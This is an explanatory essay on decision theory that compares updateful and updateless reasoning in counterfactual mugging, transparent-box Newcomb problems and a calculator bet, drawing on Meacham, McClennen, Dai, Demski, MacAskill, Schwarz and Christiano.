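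An observer can still find out what the agent believes by offering a separate bet. The agent that reports 0.1 will pay 99 cents for a ticket on heads if it is sure that Omega ignores the purchase. Bets reveal the posterior only when the agent knows that no predictor will reward or punish it for betting, a condition the mugging violates. If predictors might reward or punish any bet the agent could make, none of its bets would be a reliable guide to its beliefs.

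### Two theories that keep the posterior

An agent could buy the right tickets by following a stored table, without any beliefs about the coin. But some theories give the posterior an explicit role. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) describes "cohesive decision theory", under which an agent does what it would have wanted to bind itself to do. The paper responds to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who had argued that standard decision theory is not at fault if it leads agents to disaster only when they can't bind themselves. Meacham replies that an agent who can bind itself has extra options and so faces a different problem. If agents without that ability would do better under another rule, their losses count against the standard one.

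Meacham's rule ranks "comprehensive strategies". A strategy assigns an act to every decision problem, and a decision problem consists of the agent's current credences, its current utilities and the acts available to it. The value of a strategy CS is

CoEU(CS) = Σ_w ic(w : CS) · iu(w),

where ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and utilities. The term ic(w : CS) is the initial credence in world w on the supposition that the agent follows CS. As with ordinary expected utility, this has a causal and an evidential version.

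Meacham doesn't discuss counterfactual mugging, but the evidential version of the theory applies easily to it. When Omega asks for the money, the agent's decision problem includes its current credence of 1 in heads. The strategy of paying in that problem has the higher value because the agent's initial credence in tails is 0.5. The agent uses 0.5 to rank the strategies and 1 to identify the problem it now faces. In reply to the worry that the theory disregards what an agent has learned, Meacham likewise says that current credences affect which act the best strategy recommends, though not how the strategies are ranked.

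This gives the posterior a definite role, though perhaps not an essential one. Dai's algorithm matches sensory inputs to acts without first turning them into credences, and it gives the same answer in the mugging. Meacham's formulation needs the credence because its strategies take credences as inputs.

A second version of the theory, for agents who are unsure what their initial credences were, also uses current credences to determine the ranking. The agent averages over the initial credences it might have had, weighting each by how likely it now thinks it is, and uses its current utilities. Suppose the agent can see that the coin landed heads, but cannot remember whether it originally thought the coin was fair or thought it would land tails only once in a thousand tosses. If the agent considers the two equally likely, it gives tails an average weight of 0.2505. Paying is then worth about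 $2,430, so the agent pays.

Meacham considers why it would be reasonable to rank strategies by initial credences. If "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by one's current credences, Meacham replies, the challenge assumes what it needs to prove. Otherwise, the theory is justified to the extent that its verdicts are intuitively correct. This is a fair answer to the charge of incoherence, but it can't do much to persuade someone whose intuition is to refuse Omega.

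Meacham prefers to define an agent's "initial" credences as its "ur-priors", the credences it ought to have if it had no evidence at all, because using the credences it happened to have first seems arbitrary. In the mugging, an agent that started out certain of heads would refuse to pay if it ranked its strategies by its actual first credences, but it might pay if it ranked them by its ur-priors.

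One of Meacham's examples shows what can go wrong when the ranking leaves out current beliefs. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects that she would start drinking if she went. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. It recommends this even though she believes she would probably drink, because the theory ranks each strategy as if she would follow it to the end.

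The philosopher Edward McClennen's 1990 theory of resolute choice also allows an agent to keep its posterior beliefs. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, explains the theory with an example from the economist Peter Hammond. A person would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop. His second choice is never to take it, and his last is to become an addict. Once addicted, however, he will prefer to continue.

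A myopic chooser starts taking the drug, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated chooser predicts this and never starts. A resolute chooser starts and then stops as planned, even though by then he prefers to continue. McClennen says such a chooser treats the initial evaluation as "dispositive of evaluation in the future".

If the agent hears about the mugging before the toss, each approach gives a different result. A myopic agent plans to pay but refuses when the time comes. A sophisticated agent foresees its refusal and would spend up to $4,950 on a device that forced it to pay. A resolute agent carries out the plan without such a device, even though it knows that the coin landed heads and may prefer to keep its $100.

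To do so, it has to violate what McClennen calls separability, which requires an agent to choose at each point as it would if the rest of the problem were a new problem with no past. If the mugging began with a request for $100 after heads, with no tails branch and no earlier plan, nobody would pay. McClennen gave up separability to defend certain attitudes to risk that violate expected utility theory. His argument did not involve predictors, so someone who accepts his view of risk could still refuse Omega.

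An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that choosing against one's preferences would "defy the very notion of preference". If an agent values keeping its commitments, that value should already be part of its preferences over outcomes. The objection is serious for an agent that prefers, all things considered, to refuse but pays anyway. It has less force against cohesive decision theory, in which the agent has no all-things-considered preference to refuse. The agent agrees that paying leaves it $100 poorer in the actual branch, but it doesn't base its choice on that comparison.

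Meacham's theory also applies to more cases, because it requires no earlier plan, foresight or willpower. In Nesov's problem, the agent learns of the arrangement only after the toss, so a resolute agent has no plan about Omega to carry out unless it has made a more general resolution. An agent following the evidential version of cohesive decision theory can pay without one.

### Weights as degrees of caring

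Both theories explain the 0.5s as the agent's credences from an earlier or more ignorant standpoint. Dai suggested another explanation in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), which considers four ways to interpret the weights that an agent gives to possible worlds:

- Only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in.
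- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each one.

Dai's main complaint about all four interpretations is that the weights seem arbitrary. If they represent beliefs before any observation, they should express total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains some information. One well-known proposal treats the history of the world as the output of a universal Turing machine, an idealized general-purpose computer, running on random input. Someone still has to choose which machine, and total ignorance could not justify the choice. Dai leaned towards the fourth interpretation because arbitrariness is less of a problem for values than for beliefs.

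On this interpretation, an agent that sees heads learns that it is in a heads world but has no reason to stop caring about the worlds where the coin landed tails. It still cares about both kinds of world equally, and its answer to Omega affects both, so it doesn't need a posterior to decide whether to pay.

It doesn't need one to buy the tickets either. It pays up to $1 for the ticket on heads because the bookmaker makes the offer only in heads worlds. If it divided its weights in the usual way, it would get a "posterior" of 1 for heads, but this number would describe how it distributes its concern among the worlds where it sees heads. We can't use the side-bet test to determine whether the number is also a belief, because it would buy the same tickets either way.

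Arbitrary weights create another problem. A commenter on Dai's post asked why, if no fact determines the weights, people shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior that favours worlds where everything turns out well. One reply was that people care about other worlds and want to make those better too. The commenter was unconvinced. There are infinitely many worlds in which you succeed by default, and others in which you succeed by covering your skin in red body paint, so the commenter asked why simple, regular worlds should get special attention.

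The answer was a thought experiment in which someone gives you a conclusive argument that all possible worlds are real. Would you then put all your money into lottery tickets? If you would behave more or less as you do now, perhaps you already care more about simple worlds. The commenter called this a good point, but later said it left open what "I" would actually experience. Wishing for things had not worked in the past, which seemed to the commenter to be evidence about what sort of world this was.

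The thought experiment may show which weights people have, but it doesn't show that other weights would be a mistake. An agent that gives the heads worlds more than 100/101 of the total weight should refuse to pay Omega, even if it decides before the toss. If the weights are beliefs, the agent is wrong about a fair coin. If they are degrees of caring, the agent may know that the coin is fair and care less about what happens on tails. Whether it should pay then depends on a preference, which facts about the coin can't correct.

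### Why count a branch that did not happen?

The simplest case against paying is that the agent knows the coin landed heads and that there is no tails branch in which anyone receives $10,000. DiGiovanni objects on similar grounds to applying the ex ante standard after the toss. *Counterfactual Mugging*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the problem, contrasts it with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money if it expects the agent to leave a second box behind. An updateless agent does better in its actual situation in Newcomb's problem, but in the mugging the benefit goes to another possible self. The entry also reports that Omega's offer feels like a trick to the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who prefers an example in which the agent creates a similar situation for itself by withholding information.

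Stastny concedes in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) that the updateless act is, to a first approximation, "bad by one's current lights", and asks what could persuade someone who was not updateless from the start to take it. The essay distinguishes four reasons, which imply different things about what the paying agent believes.

**Prior commitment.** An agent that uses EDT or CDT can foresee that it would refuse to pay Omega and that committing to pay would be worthwhile. It can't list every such problem in advance, so it commits to acting however it would have wanted to commit to act if it had known about the problem at the time. Stastny calls the resulting agent "Son of EDT" or "Son of CDT". It can still update its beliefs in the ordinary way, by conditionalizing on everything it learns, but it ranks policies by the credences it had when it made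 the commitment.

This accounts for the 0.5s without requiring the tails branch to exist now. But it gives no reason to pay to an agent that meets Omega before committing. The two successor theories also disagree if Omega made its prediction before the agent committed. Son of CDT refuses, since the commitment can't have caused the prediction, while Son of EDT may pay, since the commitment is evidence about the prediction. And if an agent can still break its commitment after seeing heads, a critic can ask why it shouldn't.

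**Care for other branches.** The agent may care what happens in the tails branch, perhaps because it thinks that all the branches exist. It can then rank its acts by its posterior and still pay. Suppose it knows it is in the heads branch, is certain that the tails branch also exists, and values money equally in both. Paying costs it $100 in the heads branch and is evidence that it gains $10,000 in the tails branch, so an updateful EDT agent pays. If it is unsure whether the tails branch exists, it still pays as long as its credence that it does is above 1%. CDT agents still refuse, because they cannot cause anything in another branch.

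This reason also applies to an agent that had no chance to commit itself. On this view, the critic is wrong to call the tails branch unreal, and the agent's payment reflects its preferences and its beliefs about which branches exist. Some defenders of updatelessness do not want the argument to depend on such beliefs. *SUDT*, which sets out a simple updateless theory, uses unrealized copies of the agent to explain why the updateless answer is correct in a related problem. It then argues that the answer is correct even if no such copies exist.

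**Uncertainty about being simulated.** Omega may make its prediction by simulating the agent. If so, an agent that hears Omega's request can't be sure that the coin landed heads, because the agent might be the simulation. Suppose that Omega runs one simulation if the coin lands tails and none if it lands heads. One agent then hears the request in each branch, and that agent might reasonably have a credence of 0.5 in heads. With that credence, the expected value of paying is 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950. The agent pays because it doubts what it has been told, and its reasoning is still updateful. Even a CDT agent can reason this way, since a simulated payment would cause Omega to award the real prize.

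The side-bet test gives a misleading result for this agent. If it cares only about real money, it will buy a ticket on heads at any price below $1, because a ticket bought inside a simulation neither costs nor pays real money. It will therefore bet as if it were certain of heads, although its credence is 0.5.

Stastny thinks this reason for paying is less simple than it looks. It conflicts slightly with the assumption that Omega is honest, since Omega tells the simulated agent that the coin landed heads. A low-compute simulation of a very complex agent might not give the same answer as the original. Omega could also simulate an agent that reasons the same way but has different goals, and so doesn't care about winning money for the original.

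The number of simulations matters too. If Omega ran two simulations on tails, an agent might raise its credence in being simulated to 2/3. If it then treated each copy's choice as enough to secure the prize, it would be willing to pay nearly $20,000 for a $10,000 prize, which is a bad policy when evaluated with the prior probabilities.

Someone might adopt an updateless theory because every updateful theory seems to fail somewhere. Stastny finds this argument most persuasive as an objection to anthropic reasoning, which means inferring things from one's own existence or position in the world. Updateful theories depend on such reasoning, and it exposes some of them to guaranteed losses. Anyone who rejects them for this reason still has to choose a prior and a precise form of updateless theory, and Stastny regards both problems as unsolved.

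Of the four reasons, this one gives the strongest grounds for distrusting posteriors. But a commenter on the essay doubted that anyone who forms credences can avoid anthropic reasoning, since they have to decide how likely their own existence is under each hypothesis. Declining to update on one's existence is also an answer to that question, and it has strange consequences too. In any case, these difficulties give an agent no reason to doubt an ordinary observation of a coin. An agent that trusts Omega and rules out being a simulation can pay the $100 because it rejects every updateful theory, and still have a credence of 1 in heads.

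## Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes: choosing a rule or an act after seeing the money

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an agent can see into two boxes. The small box contains $1,000. The large box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million, and is otherwise empty. The agent sees the million and must decide whether to take only the large box or both. MacDermott and colleagues, who credit the problem to the philosophers Gibbard and Harper, assume that the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent that follows the updateless advice usually leaves with the million, and the dispute is over the further $1,000, whereas an agent that pays in counterfactual mugging ends up $100 poorer than if it had refused.

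Suppose the agent takes both boxes whenever the large one is empty, since it would gain nothing by leaving the $1,000. If its rule is to leave the $1,000 when it sees the million, it finds the million 99% of the time, so the rule is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. If its rule is always to take both boxes, it finds the million only when the predictor makes a mistake, so the rule is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. If the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of agent, leaving the $1,000 is the better rule as long as the predictor is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

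Once the agent has seen the million, it gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by leaving the $1,000. Ordinary CDT and EDT therefore recommend taking both.

The two calculations disagree for a different reason than in counterfactual mugging. There, the agent's policy had no effect on how often it saw heads, but did affect its payoff after tails. Here, the policy affects how often the agent sees the million. Let a be 1 if the agent takes the small box after seeing the million and 0 if it leaves it, and let b be the same for an empty large box. The ex ante value of the policy is

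V(a, b) = Pr(million | a) · (1,000,000 + 1,000a) + Pr(empty | a) · 1,000b,

where Pr(million | a) is 0.99 if a = 0 and 0.01 if a = 1. Conditionalizing on the million replaces that probability with 1 in both cases. The only remaining effect of a is to add $1,000.

### Two changes to the calculation

MacDermott and colleagues draw the problem as a graph whose arrows stand for influence. The prediction influences the payoff U, because it determines what is in the large box. It also influences the agent's decision D, because the agent looks into the box before deciding. The graph has a further variable for the agent's decision rule, written D̃, which assigns an act to each thing the agent might see. The rule influences both the decision and the prediction. The three theories calculate different quantities on this graph:

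- CDT uses E[U | do(D = d), obs]. Setting D from outside cuts the arrows that lead into it, so the act has no bearing on the prediction.
- EDT uses E[U | D = d, obs]. An act is evidence about the agent's rule, and so about the prediction. That is why EDT recommends taking only the large box when the box is opaque. Once the agent has seen the million, its act can tell it nothing more about what is in the box.
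- FDT uses E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]. The agent sets its whole rule, the rule influences the prediction, and the formula doesn't mention the observation.

Unlike the CDT formula, the last formula evaluates a rule instead of an act and leaves out the observation. MacDermott and colleagues find that an agent needs both changes to act as it would have committed to act. The table shows what each change does for a causal reasoner that has seen the million. The calculation that leaves out the observation but still evaluates acts needs a prior probability for the million, and the table uses 0.5.

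| What the agent evaluates | Does it condition on the million? | Leave the $1,000 | Take both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | Yes | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Rules | Yes | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Acts | No | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Rules | No | $990,010 | $11,000 |

Choosing a rule instead of an act makes no difference if the agent still conditions on seeing the million. The rule then affects the payoff only through the act it prescribes for that case. Every rule that prescribes taking both boxes on seeing the million gets $1,001,000, whatever it prescribes for an empty box, so ranking the rules amounts to ranking the two acts. MacDermott and colleagues say it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a rule after conditioning on an observation would differ from ordinary act selection, so they prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

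Ignoring the observation while still evaluating acts doesn't help a causal reasoner either, because taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the large box contains. An evidential reasoner does better. Suppose it is unsure of its own rule, and gives probability 0.5 each to leaving the $1,000 on seeing the million and to always taking both boxes. Leaving the $1,000 would then be evidence that the million is there, and is worth $1,000,000, while taking both is worth about $10,901. So this agent leaves the $1,000. But because its calculation ignores what it has seen, it also leaves the $1,000 when the large box is empty. It averages $990,000, $10 less than the best rule. An agent that evaluates rules avoids this loss.

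FDT treats every instance of the agent's decision function as changing together, whereas CDT considers only physical influence. This difference does not matter here, because an updateless version of CDT also leaves the $1,000. It does matter in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin running the same source code, where FDT and both versions of EDT recommend cooperating and both versions of CDT recommend defecting. Updating is not at issue there, because neither player observes anything relevant before choosing.

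### One output or a whole policy

An agent can choose all the entries of its rule together, or only the entry for the observation it has made. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory has existed in both forms. The algorithm that Dai applied to the urn, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, looks only for the best output for the input X it has received. McAllister writes the value of an output Y as

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

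where E ranges over the ways that all the programs the agent cares about might run. M is the probability that the agent's "mathematical intuition" assigns to E if the algorithm returns Y on input X. In February 2010 Dai revised the theory. The new version, UDT1.1, evaluates complete mappings f from inputs to outputs:

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E).

Neither formula conditions on the observation. The original version, now called UDT1, uses X only to specify which entry of the policy it is choosing. MacDermott and colleagues warn against mistaking this for updateful reasoning, because Yudkowsky and Soares also present FDT as choosing an output for the current observation.

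The two versions agree about the transparent boxes. It is better to leave the $1,000 on seeing the million, whatever the agent would do on seeing an empty box, and to take the $1,000 on seeing an empty box, whatever the agent would do on seeing the million. But suppose the predictor instead fills the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in both cases, and is still right 99% of the time.

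| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Value under the original rule | Value under the changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | Take | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Leave | Leave | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Take | Take | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Take | Leave | $10,010 | $10,010 |

UDT1.1 compares all four policies and always leaves the $1,000. UDT1 may not find this policy. Suppose it sees the million and expects that it would take the $1,000 if the box were empty. Leaving the $1,000 is then worth $10,990 and taking it is worth $11,000, so UDT1 takes it. If it instead sees an empty box and expects that it would take both boxes on seeing the million, it again does better to take the $1,000. Each choice is best given the other, and the agent gets $11,000 on average when it could have had $990,000. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* (2024) explains such failures by treating the agent's versions in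 different situations as players in a game. The players all want the same thing, but they can still settle on a combination of choices that none of them can improve by changing only its own.

UDT1 avoids this problem if its mathematical intuition links the two outputs, so that leaving the money in one case implies leaving it in the other. Dai had assumed that such links would always lead UDT1 to the best overall policy, but the following case appears to be a counterexample. One copy of an agent receives input 1, another receives input 2, and each answers A or B. Each copy gets $10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match. If the copies assume they will reason and answer alike, neither answer looks better, and they may well both say A. Under UDT1.1, both copies arrive at the same mapping from inputs to answers, such as "A on 1, B on 2", and each gives the answer that the mapping assigns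 to its input.

The revision requires a lot of computation. With two possible observations and two possible acts at each of ten steps, the agent might have to act at any of about a thousand histories, and it has roughly 10³⁰⁸ policies to compare.

### What the agent believes when it sees the million

With a 99% accurate predictor, an agent that sees the million has credence 1 that it is there, whichever rule the agent follows. If the agent was sure it would take both boxes, its prior probability for the million was 0.01, and conditionalizing gives 0.01 / 0.01 = 1. An agent that is unsure of its own rule also updates on which rule it follows. If it gave each of the two rules a probability of 0.5, seeing the million raises its credence that it will leave the $1,000 to 0.495 / 0.5 = 0.99. The figures 0.99 and 0.01 in the ex ante calculation are how often the agent would find the million under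 each rule, not its credences about the box after seeing the money.

With a perfect predictor, an agent that takes both boxes never sees the million. If the agent is certain that it will take both boxes and that the predictor is perfect, seeing the million has a prior probability of zero, so conditionalization does not define a posterior.

This difficulty affects updateful agents at least as much as updateless ones. An agent that is unsure of its own rule gives the million a positive prior probability, so it can conditionalize on seeing the money, and it then becomes certain that it will leave the $1,000. But to use EDT, the agent also needs the expected payoff of taking both boxes given that the million is there. It gives that combination a probability of zero, so the payoff is undefined and the agent can't use EDT to compare the two acts.

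We could assume the predictor makes mistakes very rarely. The posterior is then 1 however small the chance of a mistake, because that chance cancels out in the division. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (Leong 2018) considers this solution for a similar problem, Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that she will pay him in town. If the driver is perfect, a traveller who never pays can't end up in town, and asking what she would do there leads to a contradiction. Leong objects that an agent may reasonably want to act differently with a perfect predictor than with one that occasionally makes mistakes, so the approximation can change the problem.

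Leong instead proposes asking what the agent would do given an input, rather than in a situation. A traveller who refuses to pay cannot be in town, but her decision algorithm can still receive the input "you are in town" and return an output, on which the driver can base his prediction. Leong later added that updateless decision theory already works this way, since its policies assign outputs even to observations the agent could not consistently make.

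A policy can therefore specify an act where conditionalization gives no credence, and the ex ante value of the policy doesn't determine the missing credence either. Suppose that an agent who sees the million can pay c dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if the million is there, and that the predictor ignores the purchase. If the predictor is perfect and the agent's policy is to take both boxes, buying the ticket at any price adds 0 × (1 − c) = 0 to the value of the policy. If the policy is to leave the $1,000, buying the ticket adds 1 − c, so the agent should pay up to a dollar, as its posterior of 1 would suggest. An updateless agent that follows the best policy thus lacks a posterior only for observations that its own policy rules out. If it makes such an observation anyway, it can conclude that one of its assumptions was false, but it can't tell from its prior which one.

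A poorly specified predictor creates a different problem. In some versions, the predictor fills the large box if and only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000, but the setup doesn't specify what the agent will have seen. An agent who leaves the $1,000 only if the large box is empty would then make every prediction false. Meacham excludes such policies by stipulation. MacDermott and colleagues instead make the prediction depend only on how the agent would respond to seeing the million, so any policy is consistent with a reliable predictor.

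### Two verdicts on one agent

The updateful and updateless rules may not conflict, because they evaluate different things. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. In chess, checkmate is the criterion for winning, but players trying to win follow rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill suggests applying expected utility to acts, dispositions and anything else we might evaluate. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even if the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. On this view, someone who sees the million should take both boxes, but someone the predictor hasn't yet examined should become disposed to leave the $1,000.

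Abram Demski reports a similar view from conversations with Daniel Herrmann, in which updateless theories are about the best policy, while CDT and EDT are about the best act. In *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, Cole Wyeth separates theories of the best action, the best policy and the best agent to build. Wyeth holds, though, that the theory of agents should ultimately decide between CDT and EDT, if people can choose their policies at all. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) moves the updateless considerations out of decision theory. It describes them as something like cooperating with one's past self and maintains that the practical recommendations stay the same.

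MacAskill's version does not resolve the practical disagreement. It implies that an agent that leaves the $1,000 acts irrationally, although from a rational disposition. FDT also violates "Guaranteed Payoffs", a principle that MacAskill considers basic. Under this principle, an agent that is certain of its situation and of what each act would bring should choose the act with the highest payoff.

MacAskill illustrates the principle with a much harsher case. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you to death. A predictor put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right-hand box, and she makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. FDT recommends taking the left-hand box anyway. An agent with that policy almost always finds the left-hand box safe and saves $100, so the policy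 is better ex ante unless burning to death is worse than losing about 10²⁶ dollars. Demski compares someone who objects to this after seeing the bomb to a gambler who makes an excellent bet, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. But MacAskill's point is that you can still decline to take the box with the bomb, whereas a gambler who has lost can't take back the bet.

MacAskill also argues that the prior is a poor standard, using an example that depends on misreading updateless theories as ignoring evidence. Suppose you once thought you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. MacAskill claims that the prior favours avocado. Demski replied in a comment that the best policy under the prior is to choose whichever sandwich you turn out to like. If you had given avocado a 70% chance of being your favourite, always choosing avocado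 would get you your favourite 70% of the time, while choosing after tasting would always get you your favourite.

### How the agent came to face the boxes

Demski rejects the idea that the two rules merely answer different questions. In the same exchange with MacAskill, he argued that a decision problem should include a definite way of putting agents into it, which an agent's beliefs and options at a given moment don't provide. He has since defined a decision problem as a process that takes a decision procedure, consults it at one or more points, and produces a history of the world. A decision theory is then good if its procedure does well on average in a wide range of problems.

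The definition is meant to exclude cases such as the smoking lesion. In that problem, a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. CDT recommends smoking. An agent that knows it follows CDT knows that it will smoke with or without the lesion, so the correlation in the general population does not apply to it. A CDT agent that believed the correlation applied to it would be wrong about itself. Demski thinks it is unfair to criticize a theory for its advice to an agent with wrong beliefs. He proposes two ways to define when beliefs are accurate enough to count as "calibrated".

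**Observation calibration** requires each consultation of the procedure to correspond to an observation, and the beliefs supplied to the procedure to match the true probabilities given that observation. The requirement doesn't apply to observations of probability zero. The transparent boxes meet it for any procedure, because whenever an agent really sees the million, it is there. The predictor may also consult the procedure about a million that isn't there, to find out how the agent would respond.

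**Subjective-state calibration** requires the beliefs the procedure receives to match what is true across every run in which it receives them, including runs in which it does so only in the predictor's imagination. Suppose the predictor always consults the procedure about the state "I am certain the million is there". For a procedure that takes both boxes, this state occurs in every run, but the million is there in only one run out of a hundred, so a credence of 1 is not calibrated. To fix this, the predictor must consult the procedure about an agent that sees what looks like the million and knows that it may itself exist only in the predictor's imagination.

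Observation calibration favours updateless theories because it allows the predictor to ask about events that never happen. In such problems, an agent that trusts its observation can do worse on average than one that chooses a policy. Subjective-state calibration favours updateful theories, since it gives the agent the information it needs to find the right act from its current beliefs. Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems more general. Nearly every problem that meets subjective-state calibration can be reinterpreted to meet observation calibration, by treating the agent's changes of belief as conditionalization in a larger space of possibilities. Reinterpreting problems in the other direction seems to require limiting what predictors can do, although Demski is open to the two conditions being equally general.

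If we accept observation calibration and judge procedures by their average results, leaving the $1,000 is better. Demski concludes that it then no longer matters which question we ask. But a defender of MacAskill's view need not judge procedures by their average results, because that means judging from before the prediction, and whether to do so is the point in dispute. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, makes this objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Among agents that see the million, those who follow CDT leave with more money, and the same is true among agents that see an empty box if FDT tells them to leave the $1,000 there as well. FDT agents do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent meets each situation. Schwarz thinks it makes sense to count this when asking which agent an engineer should build, but even then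 the answer depends on the environment, since the engineer should build something else if somebody punished FDT agents.

Requiring calibrated beliefs also doesn't exclude the agent whose choice is in dispute. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one in a hundred agents that take both boxes sees the million, and that agent has accurate beliefs about the boxes and about itself. It can reasonably ask what to do. If the predictor is perfect, however, no such agent exists.

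Demski's other argument is that an agent consists of many decisions that serve a common purpose, and good advice should not set these decisions against one another. An agent that follows CDT and hears about the boxes before the prediction would pay up to $979,010 to force its later self to leave the $1,000. The later self, if still free to choose, would take the money. On MacAskill's view, the earlier self is right to want the restraint and the later self is right to ignore the reasons for it, so CDT recommends a conflict within one agent.

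Schwarz replies that someone who commits in advance to taking one box turns their future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. The future self no longer makes a decision, so the advice to commit implies nothing about what it should decide if it were free. This makes the two pieces of advice consistent, but an agent that needs no restraint would still avoid any losses the restraint imposes.

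Demski's argument from common purpose does not require every agent to be updateless. An agent might be uncertain about what it ultimately cares about and treat the result of Omega's coin toss as settling part of that question. It would then have no reason to pay for the sake of a branch it doesn't care about, and its decisions would not conflict. Demski describes this idea as unfinished. He also concedes that updateless theories are at a disadvantage because they need a prior as well as the agent's current beliefs, and a decision problem does not specify which prior to use. CDT and EDT do not need this extra prior, although CDT needs causal information.

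### Who gains when the agent leaves the $1,000

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski distinguishes "all-upside" cases, in which updateless reasoning benefits the agent in its actual situation, from "mixed-upside" cases such as counterfactual mugging, in which the gains go to other possible selves. In a mixed-upside case, the claim that the updateless act has a higher expected value depends entirely on the prior.

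A commenter objected that the gains go to other possible selves in both kinds of case. In the mugging, the agent that has seen heads exists whether or not it would pay, whereas in the all-upside cases a different choice can make it impossible for the agent to be in that situation. Demski agreed and restated the distinction by saying that an all-upside choice rules out some possible worlds for a certain improvement, while a mixed-upside choice does so as a gamble.

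Demski doesn't apply the distinction to the transparent boxes, but the payoffs show how it would work:

| | Leaves the $1,000 on seeing the million | Always takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor is right (99%) | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Predictor is wrong (1%) | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

With a perfect predictor, only the upper row is possible. Leaving the $1,000 then gets the agent more money in every world, regardless of the rest of its prior, so this is an all-upside case. With a 99% accurate predictor, leaving it is a gamble, but a very good one. Counterfactual mugging remains a gamble even if Omega is perfect, because the coin can still land heads.

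Even in the all-upside case, an agent that sees the million gets no more than $1,000,000 by leaving the $1,000. It benefits by getting to see the million in the first place. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* calls this a retroactive effect, meaning the decision affects the agent's own past because somebody predicted it.

An agent could accept all-upside reasoning but reject mixed-upside reasoning. It would leave the $1,000 if it knew the predictor was perfect, but it would refuse to pay Omega. Demski thinks a decision theory could work this way, and that a natural theory is unlikely to accept mixed-upside reasoning while rejecting all-upside reasoning. Another commenter doubted that such an agent would keep refusing, since before the coin toss it would expect to gain by turning itself into one that pays.

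## A bet on a calculator's answer: counting the same evidence twice

Counterfactual mugging and the transparent boxes both involve a predictor, but updateful reasoning can also go wrong without one. Paul Christiano's *EDT with updating double counts* describes a bet where this can happen. An agent gives a 50% probability to a mathematical statement X, for instance that 139,926 is a quadratic residue modulo 314,159 (meaning that some square number leaves the remainder 139,926 when divided by 314,159). It then consults a calculator that randomly corrupts its answer 1% of the time, and the calculator displays "true". Christiano thinks the agent should clearly bet as if X were 99% likely, but an EDT agent that updates on the display may bet as if X were 99.99% likely.

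Christiano makes four assumptions:

- The agent has impartial values. It wants to maximize the total winnings of all its copies and does not care which of them wins.
- The universe is big enough to contain a large number N of copies that face the same decision, each with its own calculator. The best reason to expect this, Christiano thinks, is an interpretation of quantum mechanics on which all possible outcomes of a random event occur.
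- The agent treats uncertainty about mathematics like uncertainty about a coin. X is either true for all the copies or false for all of them.
- The agent conditionalizes on what its calculator displays before it applies EDT.

All the copies that see "true" reason identically, so an EDT agent that decides to bet can infer that they all bet. Christiano sets aside looser correlations with copies that see something else.

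### The arithmetic

Suppose the bet wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false. An agent without copies who has 99% credence in X should refuse the bet, because its expected value is 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01.

With N copies, the agent has to add up what all the bettors win or lose. If X is true, 99% of the calculators correctly display "true", so 0.99N copies bet and win $0.99N between them. If X is false, only the 1% of calculators that malfunction display "true". Then 0.01N copies bet, and they lose 0.01N × $1,000 = $10N. The agent can weight these two totals by its posterior or by its prior:

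Posterior: 0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 10N ≈ +0.88N

Prior: 0.5 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 10N ≈ −4.5N

The posterior therefore favours betting, and the prior favours refusing. If the copies face this bet for many statements, half of them true, a policy of betting on "true" will cost each copy about $4.50 per statement.

To find the break-even odds, let the possible loss be L dollars instead of $1,000. If the agent uses the posterior, it is indifferent when 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.01 × 0.01 × L, so L = 9,801. It will risk up to $9,801 to win $1, as would an ordinary bettor with a credence of 9,801/9,802, or about 99.99%. If the agent uses the prior, it is indifferent when 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.5 × 0.01 × L, so L = 99. An ordinary bettor whose credence equals the posterior, 99%, would have the same break-even odds.

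### Where the evidence enters

Before the agent looks at its calculator, its odds on X are 1:1. The display is 99 times as likely if X is true as if it is false, so conditionalizing raises the odds to 99:1. The agent then asks how many copies saw the same display and will bet as it does. There are 99 times as many if X is true, so the agent multiplies its odds by 99 again and gets 9,801:1. Both factors of 99 come from the reliability of the calculators.

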